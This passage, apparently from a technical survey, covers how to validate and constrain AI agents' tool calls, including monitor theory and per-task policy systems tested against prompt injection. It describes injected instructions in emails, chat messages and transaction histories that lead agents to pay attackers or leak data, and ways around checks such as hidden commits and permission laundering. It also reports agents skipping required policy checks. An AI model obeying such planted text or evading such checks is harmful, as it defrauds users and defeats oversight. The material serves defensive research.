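The headline range of 8% to 17% is the share of near-misses among runs in which the agent tried to change data, including runs that failed. The published failure rates imply that near-misses make up roughly 7% to 16% of successful runs.

Most near-misses involved flight changes. The policy requires agents to check that a new flight's status is "available" before moving a customer to it, but they often skipped this check. Some also reused the payment method from the original reservation without checking that it was still in the customer's profile.

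These figures come from one benchmark and from models that have since been replaced. They also depend on generated guard code, which may contain mistakes, and they leave out rules about the customer's confirmation. The researchers had to add two lookup tools, including the one for flight status, so the agent could make every required check.

A near-miss does no harm if the validator looks up the booking date itself. A validator that relies on the log of calls would have to refuse the cancellation, and a replay of successful sessions would then count that correct refusal as an error.

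### Comparing the tools used with an expected list

*Introducing Plan Validation in Copilot Studio Kit* (Leibowitz, 2025) describes a simpler test that Microsoft offers for agents built with Copilot Studio. A developer supplies a sample request, a list of expected tools and a threshold for how far the agent may depart from the list. A program then compares the list with the tools the agent used. The test does not block calls while an agent is in use.

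In the example, a user in Colorado asks for parks with interesting things to do and a proper place to camp. The developer expects the agent to use three tools, which look up parks, activities and campgrounds. The agent used all three in one run, but in another it skipped the campground tool and wrote about camping from what the model had learned in training. The answers looked equally good, but the second could have sent the user to a campground that had closed.

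The comparison shows that the agent called the expected tools, or most of them if the threshold allows exceptions. It does not check whether the agent passed the right arguments or used the results. An airline agent could look up one reservation, cancel a different one, and still match a list that contains the lookup and cancellation tools. The comparison also does not check the order of calls, so the agent would still match if it canceled first and looked up the reservation afterwards.

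The near-miss method is more precise on these points because it searches only the results from before the change for the information that the guard code needs. It also accepts a different tool that returned the same information, while a test with a fixed list would count it as a deviation. However, the near-miss method needs guard code for every tool that changes data. An expected-tool test needs only a list of tools for each sample request, so a developer can write one in minutes, even for an agent with no formal policy.

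### What to retest when a tool changes

These results apply only to the tools as they were during the test. Even renaming an argument can disable a rule. Mondl and colleagues reduce this risk by checking every rule against the Cedar schema when the rules load, which catches rules that read fields the schema no longer declares.

But many of their rules treat a call's arguments as a single piece of text, whose contents the schema cannot check. One rule looks for a field called "purpose" and blocks the call if the value is anything but "patient care". If a developer renamed the field to "reason", the rule would still load without an error, but it would let through calls it should block. Another rule blocks a write unless the text contains a patient reference in an exact format, so an extra space after a colon would make it block every write, including valid ones.

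*NOMOS* repeats some of its structural checks whenever it loads a set of rules. These checks can find a rule that no remaining tool can satisfy, for example after a developer removes the login tool. Only compilation checks that tools still take the arguments the rules read, so a developer who renames an argument has to compile the policy again.

No structural check can detect a change in a tool's behavior if its name and arguments stay the same. Suppose the reservation lookup starts returning booking times in local time instead of universal time. The 24-hour rule would still run, but it would be wrong by several hours for some customers. Replaying old sessions would not reveal the error because they contain the old results, so the tester has to record new sessions.

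| Change to a tool | What to retest |
|---|---|
| An argument gets a new name or format | Every rule that reads the argument, with one call it should accept and one it should refuse |
| A tool disappears | Rules that only this tool could satisfy |
| A new tool arrives | Whether existing rules should cover it, and whether it offers a way around them |
| Results have a new format or meaning | Every predicate that reads the results, using newly recorded sessions |
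| A call has a new effect | The written policy and the rules for that tool, followed by complete tasks |

The tests may need changes too. If an airline adds a tool that returns only a reservation's booking date, the developer has to update the near-miss search to accept it as a source for the 24-hour rule and revise any expected-tool list that names the old lookup. Otherwise both tests will report a missing check when the agent has made one.

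## Why open-ended tools defeat a complete specification

Twenty action models are enough to check ten trillion ten-step plans, but only if each model describes everything its action can do and the list of actions stays fixed. Neither condition holds for a general-purpose agent, which can run a program it has just written, load a tool its owner doesn't know about, and act on names and addresses it finds while working.

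*PolicyBank* (2026) uses the term "policy gap" for any difference between an organisation's written policy and what the organisation wants. Even a perfect translation of the written policy into formal rules would preserve these gaps.

For general-purpose agents, such gaps have five causes. Some limit every possible validator, while others make a specification very long or too restrictive.

### Tools that take a program as an argument

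In the agent's action vocabulary, a shell tool is a single action with one argument, a string that the shell runs as commands. With the argument `ls reports`, it lists the contents of a folder, and with `rm -r reports`, it deletes the folder. Nobody can write a fixed list of the tool's effects, because they depend on the commands in the argument. A tool that runs Python code has the same problem.

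Rice's theorem, from 1953, limits how well a validator can work out in advance what the program will do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether the program has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives an example for agents: "This agent stays within its refund limit".

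No validator can always determine whether a script will delete a customer database. Suppose a script runs another program, which does not touch the database, and then deletes the database. The deletion happens only if the other program finishes. A validator that could always determine whether such a script deletes the database could therefore also determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

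The theorem rules out a validator that always reaches a verdict, accepts every safe program and refuses every unsafe one. A validator can still refuse every unsafe program if it also refuses some safe ones. For example, it could accept only commands that list a folder inside the project. It would not need to predict what arbitrary programs do, but it would block many harmless ones. A time limit on scripts also helps, because a validator could run a script for that long in an isolated copy of the system and observe the result. However, the script might behave differently on the real system, for instance if a website returned a different page.

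Even the much simpler question of whether a shell command is well formed is hard to answer without errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a checker that tests a command's syntax, confirms that the program exists on the machine, and compares the options with the program's help text. On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the faulty commands but also flagged about 10% of the good ones. It skipped the options comparison for about 9% of the programs because it could not extract any options. The three checks don't cover a command's effects, so a well-formed command that deletes the wrong folder would pass them all.

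*CARE* (2026) describes a checker for unsafe commands. It uses fixed rules when a command's structure and target make clear whether it is unsafe, and sends the remaining commands to a language model, so the fixed rules are incomplete by design.

### Tools the agent finds while it works

A validator's author also needs to know which tools to describe. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment in which the agent starts without a list of tools. The agent describes what it needs in ordinary language, and a search function returns the closest matches from 5,571 tools, which come from 276 servers and cover 204 applications such as Gmail and GitHub. The agent can then load and call the matching tools.

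Each tool comes with a schema for its arguments and a description in English, but neither gives the tool's preconditions and effects in a form a validator can use. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) argues similarly that the natural-language conditions in agents' "skills" are much harder to verify than typed contracts between programs.

The number of available tools is growing quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 Model Context Protocol servers.

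| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |
| Share of downloads: tools that change something | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads: general-purpose tools | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |

The number of tools rose 36-fold in 13 months, or by roughly 13,000 a month. The download figures are less certain. They cover only 3,854 of the servers and count installations, not calls. A language model classified which servers were general-purpose, and human experts agreed with it in 72% of the cases they checked. The tool count also excludes private tools, and no single agent uses more than a small part of the total.

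If writing an action model took one hour per tool, one person would need nearly three years to cover the collection from Xi and colleagues and almost 90 years to cover Stein's. An organisation can avoid most of this work by approving thirty tools and blocking the rest, but its agent will then fail at any task that needs a blocked tool. Registries could also shift the work to tool publishers by requiring a formal contract for each tool.

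A contract would help less with general-purpose tools. Stein notes that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has clear risks, while a browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware. A precise description of everything a browser tool can do would have to cover every website, so it has the same problem as a description of the shell.

### Targets the agent learns by reading

Suppose a user tells an agent in a workplace chat, "Summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team." The user has not given the article's web address, so the agent has to find it in Bob's message. An attacker could have posted a message telling the agent to open a different link. This is a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Whether the agent follows Bob's link or the attacker's, it proposes to open an address it found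 in a chat message.

*NOMOS* measured how a rule that blocks such calls affects legitimate tasks. The test used AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace chat service, with 105 combinations of a legitimate task and an attack. One set of compiled rules let 15 attacks through because a predicate read an argument that the tools did not have. The repaired rule blocked writes to any channel, person or address that the user had not named, which stopped all 15 attacks. But in runs without an attack, the agent completed only 14.3% of legitimate tasks under the repaired rule, compared with 57.1% before the repair and 90.5% without any rules.

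The cost was much lower in the other three areas that AgentDojo covers:

| Area | Attacks that succeeded without rules | Attacks executed with rules | Tasks completed without rules | Tasks completed with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 0.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

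The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but those in Slack and office work are too large for that. *NOMOS* attributes most of the variation to how often a legitimate task requires the agent to act on something it found by reading. In most of the banking tasks, the agent pays someone the user named or had already paid. In Slack, following up on what other people have posted is a normal part of the work.

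Loosening the rule lets some attacks through. The banking rule allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and in 8 of 288 attack runs the agent sent an injected payment to one of these payees. The same rule also blocked a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill the user had asked the agent to pay. In a travel run with another model, the agent followed an injected instruction and emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The rule allowed the email because it checked only who had named the address.

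AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote their own. Their experiment shows the drawbacks of only one rule, and they did not test whether other information about a target could distinguish the two cases.

A list of approved values has a similar limit. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a validator that builds such a list from earlier harmless runs. The list covers recipients, accounts, files and other arguments whose values come from a finite or slowly changing pool. It leaves out message texts and web addresses because they change with every call. If a tool posts text to a web address, none of its arguments are on the list, so the validator has to treat the call as ambiguous.

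### The same call in two different tasks

Suppose an agent proposes to email a salary spreadsheet to the company's accountant. The call is correct if the user asked the agent to send the accountant the payroll, but a serious mistake if the user asked it to tidy up a folder. The tool, the arguments and the file are the same in both cases, so a rule that checks only these will either allow both calls or block both, and must be wrong in one case.

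The rule would need the user's request as an input, and the request is in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an Android app, which usually has one purpose. Its developer can choose the permissions it needs from a fixed set, and the user sees them at installation. A general-purpose agent has no equivalent fixed purpose, because the user defines the task when making the request and may change it later. They conclude that such agents need policies specific to each task. This has led several groups to generate a new policy for each request.

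Some policies also contain words with no settled meaning, such as "sensitive". A company could define it as "in a file labelled confidential". A program can check for the label, but it will let through an unlabelled salary list and block a lunch menu labelled by mistake. A longer definition would correct these two cases, but a general-purpose agent can come across almost any kind of document, so the definition would keep needing additions.

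Some words may have no correct definition. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues that some predicates are "genuinely grey". If reasonable people would label the same case differently, better measurement cannot find a right answer. An organisation can still choose one, but it would then be setting a new requirement, not working out what the old one meant.

The paper also compares two mistakes in choosing which criteria a program should check. Using a language model to judge something that one line of code could settle wastes money, but the company can see the waste by counting model calls. A program given a criterion that needs judgement will certify compliance that nobody has assessed, and its verdict will look like any other. This second mistake is a good reason not to add a predicate called "sensitive" to a formal policy before people have agreed on what it tests.

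### Permitted calls with a forbidden result

Checks on single calls can also miss the combined effect of several calls. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary to someone outside the company. The agent has permission to use all three tools, and each call passes its check. The researchers call this permission laundering. A filter that searches outgoing messages for passages copied from the document may find none, because the summary uses different words.

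*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a general version of the problem. It represents an agent's capabilities as a network in which gaining a new capability can require two others at once. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability alone may therefore reach it together. For example, if one agent had a list of customers' addresses and the other had a mail account, they could send those customers fraudulent messages only by working together. The paper describes its mathematics as intentionally minimal. It concludes that approving components one at a time does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. This result does not rule out checking the combination.

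In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) looked for such routes in a commercial coding agent. The agent listed every tool its harness offered in one session, recorded whether each was visible at the start, and classified the tools by ten kinds of effect. Of the 143 tools, 43 were visible at the start and 100 appeared only after a search. The 43 visible tools already covered all ten kinds of effect, so the search added no new kinds in this session.

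Takashita then took each kind of effect in turn and removed from the inventory every tool that declared it, apart from the shell. Five of the ten effects remained possible through the shell:

- writing a file;
- starting a process;
- reaching the network;
- changing the code repository;
- reading secrets such as passwords from the environment.

The other five were changing an external service, publishing something, contacting a person, starting another agent and scheduling a future action. The shell could not do these because it lacked the necessary credentials. Withholding credentials therefore prevented these actions, which blocking tools by name would not have done.

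The evidence comes from one session in which one agent classified its own tools from their descriptions. Takashita calls the inventory "a reading, not an audit". It does not show whether the agent could carry out each action, and it does not account for the harness's permission settings, which may have blocked some calls. It is also stronger evidence about the power of a shell than about combinations of narrow tools.

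A blocks-world validator does not have this problem, because its state contains everything about earlier moves that matters later. A validator for the confidential document would need its state to record where the summary came from. Systems that track data flow, including the one from Jiang and colleagues, add this record, but they can follow only data that passes through them.

### The level of the policy and the level of the check

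People usually state a policy in terms of their work, such as "Do not commit code until the tests pass." A check has to act on something more concrete. If it searches shell commands for `git commit`, the agent can accidentally get past it by running a script it wrote earlier that includes a commit, because the tool call contains only the script's name. *ActPlane* (2026) uses a hidden commit of this kind to argue for enforcement in the operating system, where every process that a script starts is visible.

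Its benchmark results suggest that the difference matters. The system resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the four alternatives, two of which checked tool calls. But a third alternative also worked inside the operating system and gave the agent no feedback about what it had blocked, so better visibility is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Moving the check down to the operating system means writing its rules in terms of files, processes and network connections. Schneider called this vocabulary a coarse basis for security policies, which often have to approximate what people want as a result. In the operating system's records, a refund and a seat change may both appear as an encrypted connection to the airline's server. The airline's refund tool has the information to tell them apart, but a check inside that tool covers only refunds made through it. Anyone who wants the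 coverage of both checks has to specify how the two levels correspond.

Real systems have failed because their checks were incomplete. Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven attacks on agents and discuss a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face.

### McCarthy's qualification problem

Two older results explain parts of this. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated the first with a puzzle about getting a group of people across a river in a small boat. Someone hears the solution and objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. If you add that the boat is sound and has oars, the person suggests that a sea monster might swallow it. You could add that nothing can go wrong with the boat, but McCarthy considered that cheating, because people understand the puzzle without being told this.

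The qualification problem is that no finite list of preconditions covers everything that could prevent an action from working. It differs from the frame problem, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy's point is an observation about the world rather than a proven result like Rice's theorem.

The qualification problem affects tools found at run time, because an author may list a tool's main preconditions but cannot foresee every way it might fail. It also affects rules about which actions are acceptable. "The agent may send the payroll to the accountant" seems clear until the accountant has left the company, or until someone has added medical notes to the spreadsheet. Any list of exceptions would be incomplete. The problem does not explain why calls that are each permitted can together leak data, or why a program's behaviour is hard to predict.

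The airline agent's policy cannot mention every circumstance in which a cancellation would be wrong either. But because the agent has fourteen fixed tools, the same kinds of cases recur, so the airline can learn the common exceptions and send unusual cases to a human. A general-purpose agent meets new kinds of exceptions with each new kind of task.

McCarthy wanted a form of reasoning that assumes nothing else is wrong unless there is a reason to think so. A validator that accepts every plan satisfying the listed conditions relies on the same assumption. This is harmless in a puzzle, but when the validator checks an agent's plans, it wrongly accepts any plan that fails only because of an unlisted exception. A validator could instead accept only plans for which there is proof that no exception applies, but then it would reject almost every plan.

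### Schneider's theorem on run-time monitors

Schneider's theorem is that a run-time monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property. His argument starts from the fact that a monitor has information only about the steps so far in one execution, not about future steps or other executions that might have happened.

Write P(σ) for "execution σ is acceptable", τσ for an execution that begins with τ and continues with σ, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of σ. The monitor's limited knowledge leads to three conditions:

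1. A set of executions Π satisfies the policy exactly when every σ in Π satisfies P(σ). The monitor has to judge each execution separately.
2. If P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false for every σ. The monitor must stop a violation when it occurs, because the execution might end before any later step could put it right.
3. If P(σ) is false, then P(σ[..i]) is false for some i. The monitor has to reach its refusal after finitely many steps.

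Schneider applied these conditions to three common types of policy. Access control satisfies all of them, because a violation is a single forbidden operation. A rule that nobody may wait forever for a service fails the third condition, because any wait might still end, but a rule that limits waits to sixty seconds is a safety property.

A rule against leaking information fails the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then sends a colleague the single word "Yes". Whether this reveals anything about a salary depends on what the agent would have sent if the salary had been different. A monitor that observes only the actual execution cannot determine this.

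A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider gives the example of a monitor with two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when a file is read, and from then on it refuses every attempt to send a message. The rule is safe and easy to check, but an office assistant that followed it could never read a report and then email the summary its user asked for.

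The theorem therefore explains why a leak of information, one of the most important combined effects, has no exact run-time check. It explains little about newly found tools, targets in chat messages or the meaning of "sensitive". For tools that run programs, it also suggests a way around Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will stay within a refund limit. The limit is a safety property, so a monitor can add up the refunds as the program requests them and block any that would take the total over the limit.

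A run-time monitor can check each refund before the money moves if every refund has to pass through it. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that run-time monitors observe effects after execution, when the damage may already have happened, but this describes monitors that read logs afterwards.

A rule must be a safety property to be enforced exactly, but some safety properties still can't be. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined the theorem by separating actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, an agent's validator can block an outgoing email, but if an incoming email breaks a rule, the validator can only record the violation.

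Schneider's theorem does not cover programs that analyse a plan before it runs, such as the verifier in *Soteria*. But if the plan includes running a script, the verifier has to predict what the script will do, and Rice's theorem applies again.

### What is impossible and what is only expensive

*Grading the Graders* (2026) gives three reasons why no verifier can be complete for every property. Some properties concern the behaviour of arbitrary programs, where Rice's theorem applies. Some depend on facts about the outside world, which no formal procedure can settle by itself. Others are subjective and have no correct answer to check against. The paper adds that a verifier can still be complete within a restricted domain, such as checking whether a proof follows the rules of a logic.

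The same distinction can be drawn for each of the five causes:

| Cause | What no validator can do | What is possible with more work or more refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Programs as arguments | Predict the behaviour of every program correctly | Accept a few known forms; stop forbidden effects as they occur |
| Tools found at run time | Apply a description of a tool that nobody has described | Describe each tool before allowing it, and refuse the rest |
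| Targets learned by reading | Separate a legitimate target from a planted one when all its inputs are identical | Record more about where targets come from; ask the user |
| Dependence on the task and on vague words | Find the right answer where the owners have none | Agree on definitions; write rules for one task at a time |
| Permitted calls that combine | Detect every leak, and nothing else, by watching one execution | Track where data came from, and refuse some harmless messages |

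The limits in the middle column apply only under certain conditions. The limit for targets depends entirely on the validator's inputs, so a validator with better records might separate cases that the *NOMOS* rule could not. The limit for programs matters only if the agent can run its own programs, which the airline agent cannot do.

The right-hand column shows most of the practical difficulty, which can be severe. The rule that stopped every attack on Slack was possible to write and took little compute to run, but with it the agent could complete only about one legitimate task in seven. An organisation could describe every tool its agent is likely to need, but it would have to keep adding descriptions as new tools appeared. *Towards an Agent Operating System* calls it an open problem to write a complete formal specification of what an agent is meant to do.

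## Writing a new policy for each task

A general-purpose agent needs a tool for sending money when a user asks it to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but not when the user asks it to "summarize my inbox". No fixed rule on that tool suits both requests, so some researchers have a language model write a new policy for each request. A program enforces the policy during the task and discards it afterward.

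How much a task-specific policy helps depends on what it can express. A list of permitted tools can block payments during the inbox task. The refund task needs the payment tool, so the same kind of list would allow any payment to anyone. The policy can't name the recipient in advance because the agent learns whom to refund only when it reads the transaction history.

### Conseca: rules written before the agent starts

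*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an early Google prototype of the idea. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names, email addresses and the date. The developer leaves out anything an attacker could have written, such as the text of an email.

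For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may call it, which patterns the arguments must match, and a reason in English that a person can check. For example, when a user called Alice asks the agent to "Get unread emails related to work and respond to any that are urgent", the resulting policy forbids deleting emails. It allows sending them if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". The last condition is a guess about how people write subject lines, and it would block a reply to an urgent message headed "Server down".

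The prototype used Gemini 1.5 Pro and was tested on 20 tasks involving files and email. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without a policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed almost the same number (12.2) with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade every change.

The evidence on security is thinner. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email, in which an employee asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded those messages even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

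Conseca cannot write a good policy for the refund because the transaction history is not available when the model writes the rules. The rule on payments therefore has to allow any recipient or none. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit with a similar example, a request to do whatever a manager's email asks. They also point out that Conseca checks each call separately, so it would not stop an agent from flooding someone's inbox with individually harmless emails.

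### Progent: rules that change as results arrive

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on their arguments. A rule can compare numbers, match patterns or test whether a value is on a list. Forbidding rules take priority, and the program blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request. After each tool call, the model decides whether that kind of call could require a change to the policy. It makes this decision without seeing the call's result, which might contain planted instructions. The model reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that a change could be required.

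A solver then compares the two policies. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver checks whether the new policy, P′, allows any call that the current policy, P, does not. If it finds none, the program applies P′ automatically. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval, either from the user or under a preset rule.

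Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post on Slack. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
3. The lookup returns the account name "alice", and the model restricts Slack messages to that name. This is a narrowing and takes effect at once.
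4. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver reports an expansion, which the approver can refuse.

The guarantee is that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, not that each narrowing is correct. In the refund task, the first policy might allow payments to anyone, and the model could restrict them to one account after reading the transaction history. If text planted in the history led the model to choose the attacker's account, the solver would still classify the change as a narrowing, because the first policy already allowed payments to that account.

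Shi and colleagues criticise Conseca for lacking this check, but Conseca doesn't need it. It writes its policy once, from trusted information, so an attacker has no later update to exploit. Progent needs the check because its model reads untrusted results.

With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of planted instructions, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the system approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The results are therefore weak evidence about the solver's guarantee, which is useful only if somebody refuses bad expansions. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which reduced the share to 2.5% without any updates. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion,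 no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

### A re-run on banking tasks

*NOMOS*, the policy compiler paper, tested Progent's public code on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Gemma 4 26B served as the agent and also wrote the policies.

| Safeguard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
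| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| *NOMOS* | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Progent stopped most attacks but also lowered the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks by 16.7 percentage points. With so few tasks, the true loss could be from about 4 to 31 points, and the difference between the two safeguards on tasks without an attack could be due to chance. The test also comes from the developers of a competing system. Using a different model, Shi and colleagues found little or no loss on AgentDojo as a whole, so the larger loss may come from the banking tasks, Gemma's policies or both.

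The 16 attacks that got past Progent all occurred in four tasks. In nine of the attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill as they had the month before. In three, the user had named a file containing the bill. The other four attacks occurred in refund tasks, where the recipient appeared only in the transaction history. None of the requests gave the recipient's account, and *NOMOS* concludes that a policy derived from them could not restrict which account received the money.

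The fixed *NOMOS* rule checks payees against the user's messages and the transaction history. In the same four tasks, it blocked all 37 attempts to pay the attacker, but it also blocked payment of the legitimate bill mentioned earlier.

### Sapien: rules about results that do not exist yet

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a rule refer to a result that the agent will obtain later, such as "anyone who appears as a sender in the history". A policy writer can therefore restrict the recipient without reading the transaction history. The team is mostly from Google and includes both Conseca authors.

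The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, including the format of their results. It drafts a policy with an explanation, then checks the draft against a list of common faults and writes a final version. The agent receives a copy, which helps it plan calls the policy will allow.

The policy is a regular expression that describes which sequences of tool calls the agent may carry out. A dot means "then", a plus sign means "either of these" and a star means "any number of times". A double bar joins two subtasks whose steps the agent may mix, as long as it keeps each subtask's steps in order.

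Tiffany and colleagues describe the refund policy only in words. In their notation, with invented names for the data fields and for a function that counts days, it could look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
           amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week))

def last_week():
    return [t for t in history.result
            if t.incoming and days_since(t.date) <= 7]

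def paid_me_last_week(recipient):
    return recipient in [t.sender for t in last_week()]

def received_last_week(amount):
    return amount in [t.amount for t in last_week()]
```

The first line requires the agent to list the transactions and stores the result under the name "history". The second and third lines allow one payment if the recipient and the amount each pass a test. The functions below define these tests in ordinary Python.

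Suppose Ann sent the user $40 on Monday, and this was the only incoming payment of the past week. The description of an older transaction contains planted text that tells the agent to send $900 to Eve. The agent's calls might then go as follows:

1. The agent lists the transactions. The policy allows nothing else at this point, so the program would have refused even the correct refund. It runs the call and stores the result.
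2. The agent follows the planted text and proposes to send $900 to Eve. Eve is not among last week's senders, so the recipient test returns false. The program refuses the call and tells the agent which test failed, with the code of that test.
3. The agent proposes to send $40 to Ann. Both tests return true and the payment goes through. The policy has no further steps, so the program would refuse a second payment.

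The model that wrote the policy never received Ann's name or the planted text, so that text could not change the tests, even if it misled the agent.

The policy still has a gap. Each test in the published grammar receives the value of one argument, so this policy checks the recipient and the amount separately. If Eve had sent the user one cent last week, she would pass as one of last week's senders and $40 would pass as one of last week's amounts, so a hijacked agent could pay Ann's $40 to Eve. The policy could also require that exactly one payment arrived last week, but then any second payment would block a legitimate refund. Tiffany and colleagues accept that Sapien allows everyone who fits the user's description, and suggest that a future version could ask which person the user meant.

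The policy writer also has to choose a meaning for "last week". The code above counts back seven days, but the user may have meant the previous calendar week.

### Instructions in a named source, and questions for a model

Some requests give the agent no idea of the work until it has read something. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the first policy is short:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
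```

The word "defer" leaves part of the policy unwritten until the agent has loaded the page. A function called gen_todo then turns the page's contents into an instruction, and the policy writer produces rules for that instruction. If the page lists two tasks, such as forwarding an invoice to the accounts department and emailing a summary to Alice, the new rules allow the agent to forward one message and send one email, each to a fixed recipient.

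Here the policy writer does read outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user asked for this by making the page part of the instructions. An attacker who can edit the list can add a task without tricking the model.

Ordinary code also can't determine whether an email is a faithful summary of a document. For conditions like this, a policy can ask a language model a yes-or-no question and give it only the texts it needs to compare. Planted text in the document might fool this model into answering yes. But the fixed parts of the policy would still apply, so the agent could send only one email, and only to Alice.

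When the agent mixes calls from two subtasks, it may be unclear which subtask a call belongs to. If both begin with an inbox search, for example, the program keeps every possible match between searches and subtasks, each with its own stored results, and drops those that a later call rules out.

| | Conseca | Progent | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on arguments | Patterns | Patterns, comparisons, lists of values | Any Python test, or a question to a model |
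| Order and number of calls | No | Only by changing the rules between calls | Yes |
| Values from earlier results | No | Once a model has copied them into new rules | Yes, by reference |
| When a model writes rules | Before the task | Before the task and after some results | Before the task, and when the request points to instructions elsewhere |

### A test that assumes the agent is hijacked

Most tests of these systems plant an instruction and count how often the agent carries it out, so the result depends partly on how well the agent's model resists such instructions. Tiffany and colleagues wanted to measure the policy alone, so they assumed that an attacker already controls the agent. An attack then counts as blocked only if the policy allows no sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

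The test makes equally pessimistic assumptions about the other models. It assumes that every yes-or-no question gets the answer the attacker wants, and that any open part of the policy allows every tool if the system fills it in from text an attacker could have written. It treats the policy writer as trustworthy only when the writer's input contains no such text.

To decide whether a policy blocks an attack, the researchers checked whether it forbids a tool that the attack needs. For AgentDojo, they also checked whether the policy would allow the benchmark's own example of the attack. They then used Gemini 3.8 Flash to search for another way to carry out the attack under the policy, and judged the remaining cases by hand, so a "blocked" verdict can be based on their judgement rather than on a proof.

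Sapien was compared with a list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote separately for each task. The figures show the share of attacks blocked, so an agent with no policy would score 0%.

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon sample, tool list | Toolathlon sample, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
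| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

Each AgentDojo figure covers 949 combinations of a task and an attack. The Toolathlon sample has only 40 attacks, so the differences between models there are uncertain. The researchers ran the full set of 212 Toolathlon attacks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sapien blocked 64.6% of them, and the tool list blocked 32.4%.

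The tool list is a weaker baseline than Conseca or Progent, both of which can restrict arguments, and its writer had no second pass to correct mistakes. The comparison shows that detailed policies block more than a list of tools, but not how much of the gain comes from Sapien tracking order and earlier results. Sapien's figures are also not comparable with Progent's 1.0%, which is the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent that could ignore them.

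The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to compare directly. Each of AgentDojo's four areas has 11 to 28 tools, while Toolathlon has over 600 and much longer tasks. The attacks also differed, so we can't conclude from this comparison that policies become weaker as the number of tools grows. On AgentDojo, the researchers paired every task with every attack in the same area. Many of these attacks need a tool that the task does not, so even a list of allowed tools blocks most of them.

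Toolathlon does not include attacks, so the researchers wrote one or two for each task, targeting the tools and data that the task uses. In one task, the agent compiles feedback from job interviews into a file, and the attack changes a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. A tool list cannot block this attack without also blocking the task.

The researchers also removed Toolathlon's Python tool from every agent, because with it an agent could do almost anything. They kept the terminal but required Sapien's policies to restrict which commands it could run, for example to the search program grep. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien's tests cannot check whether an arbitrary program matches the user's intent. The 64.6% figure therefore applies to an agent with hundreds of fairly specific tools, not to one that can run any code it writes.

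### The attacks that remained possible

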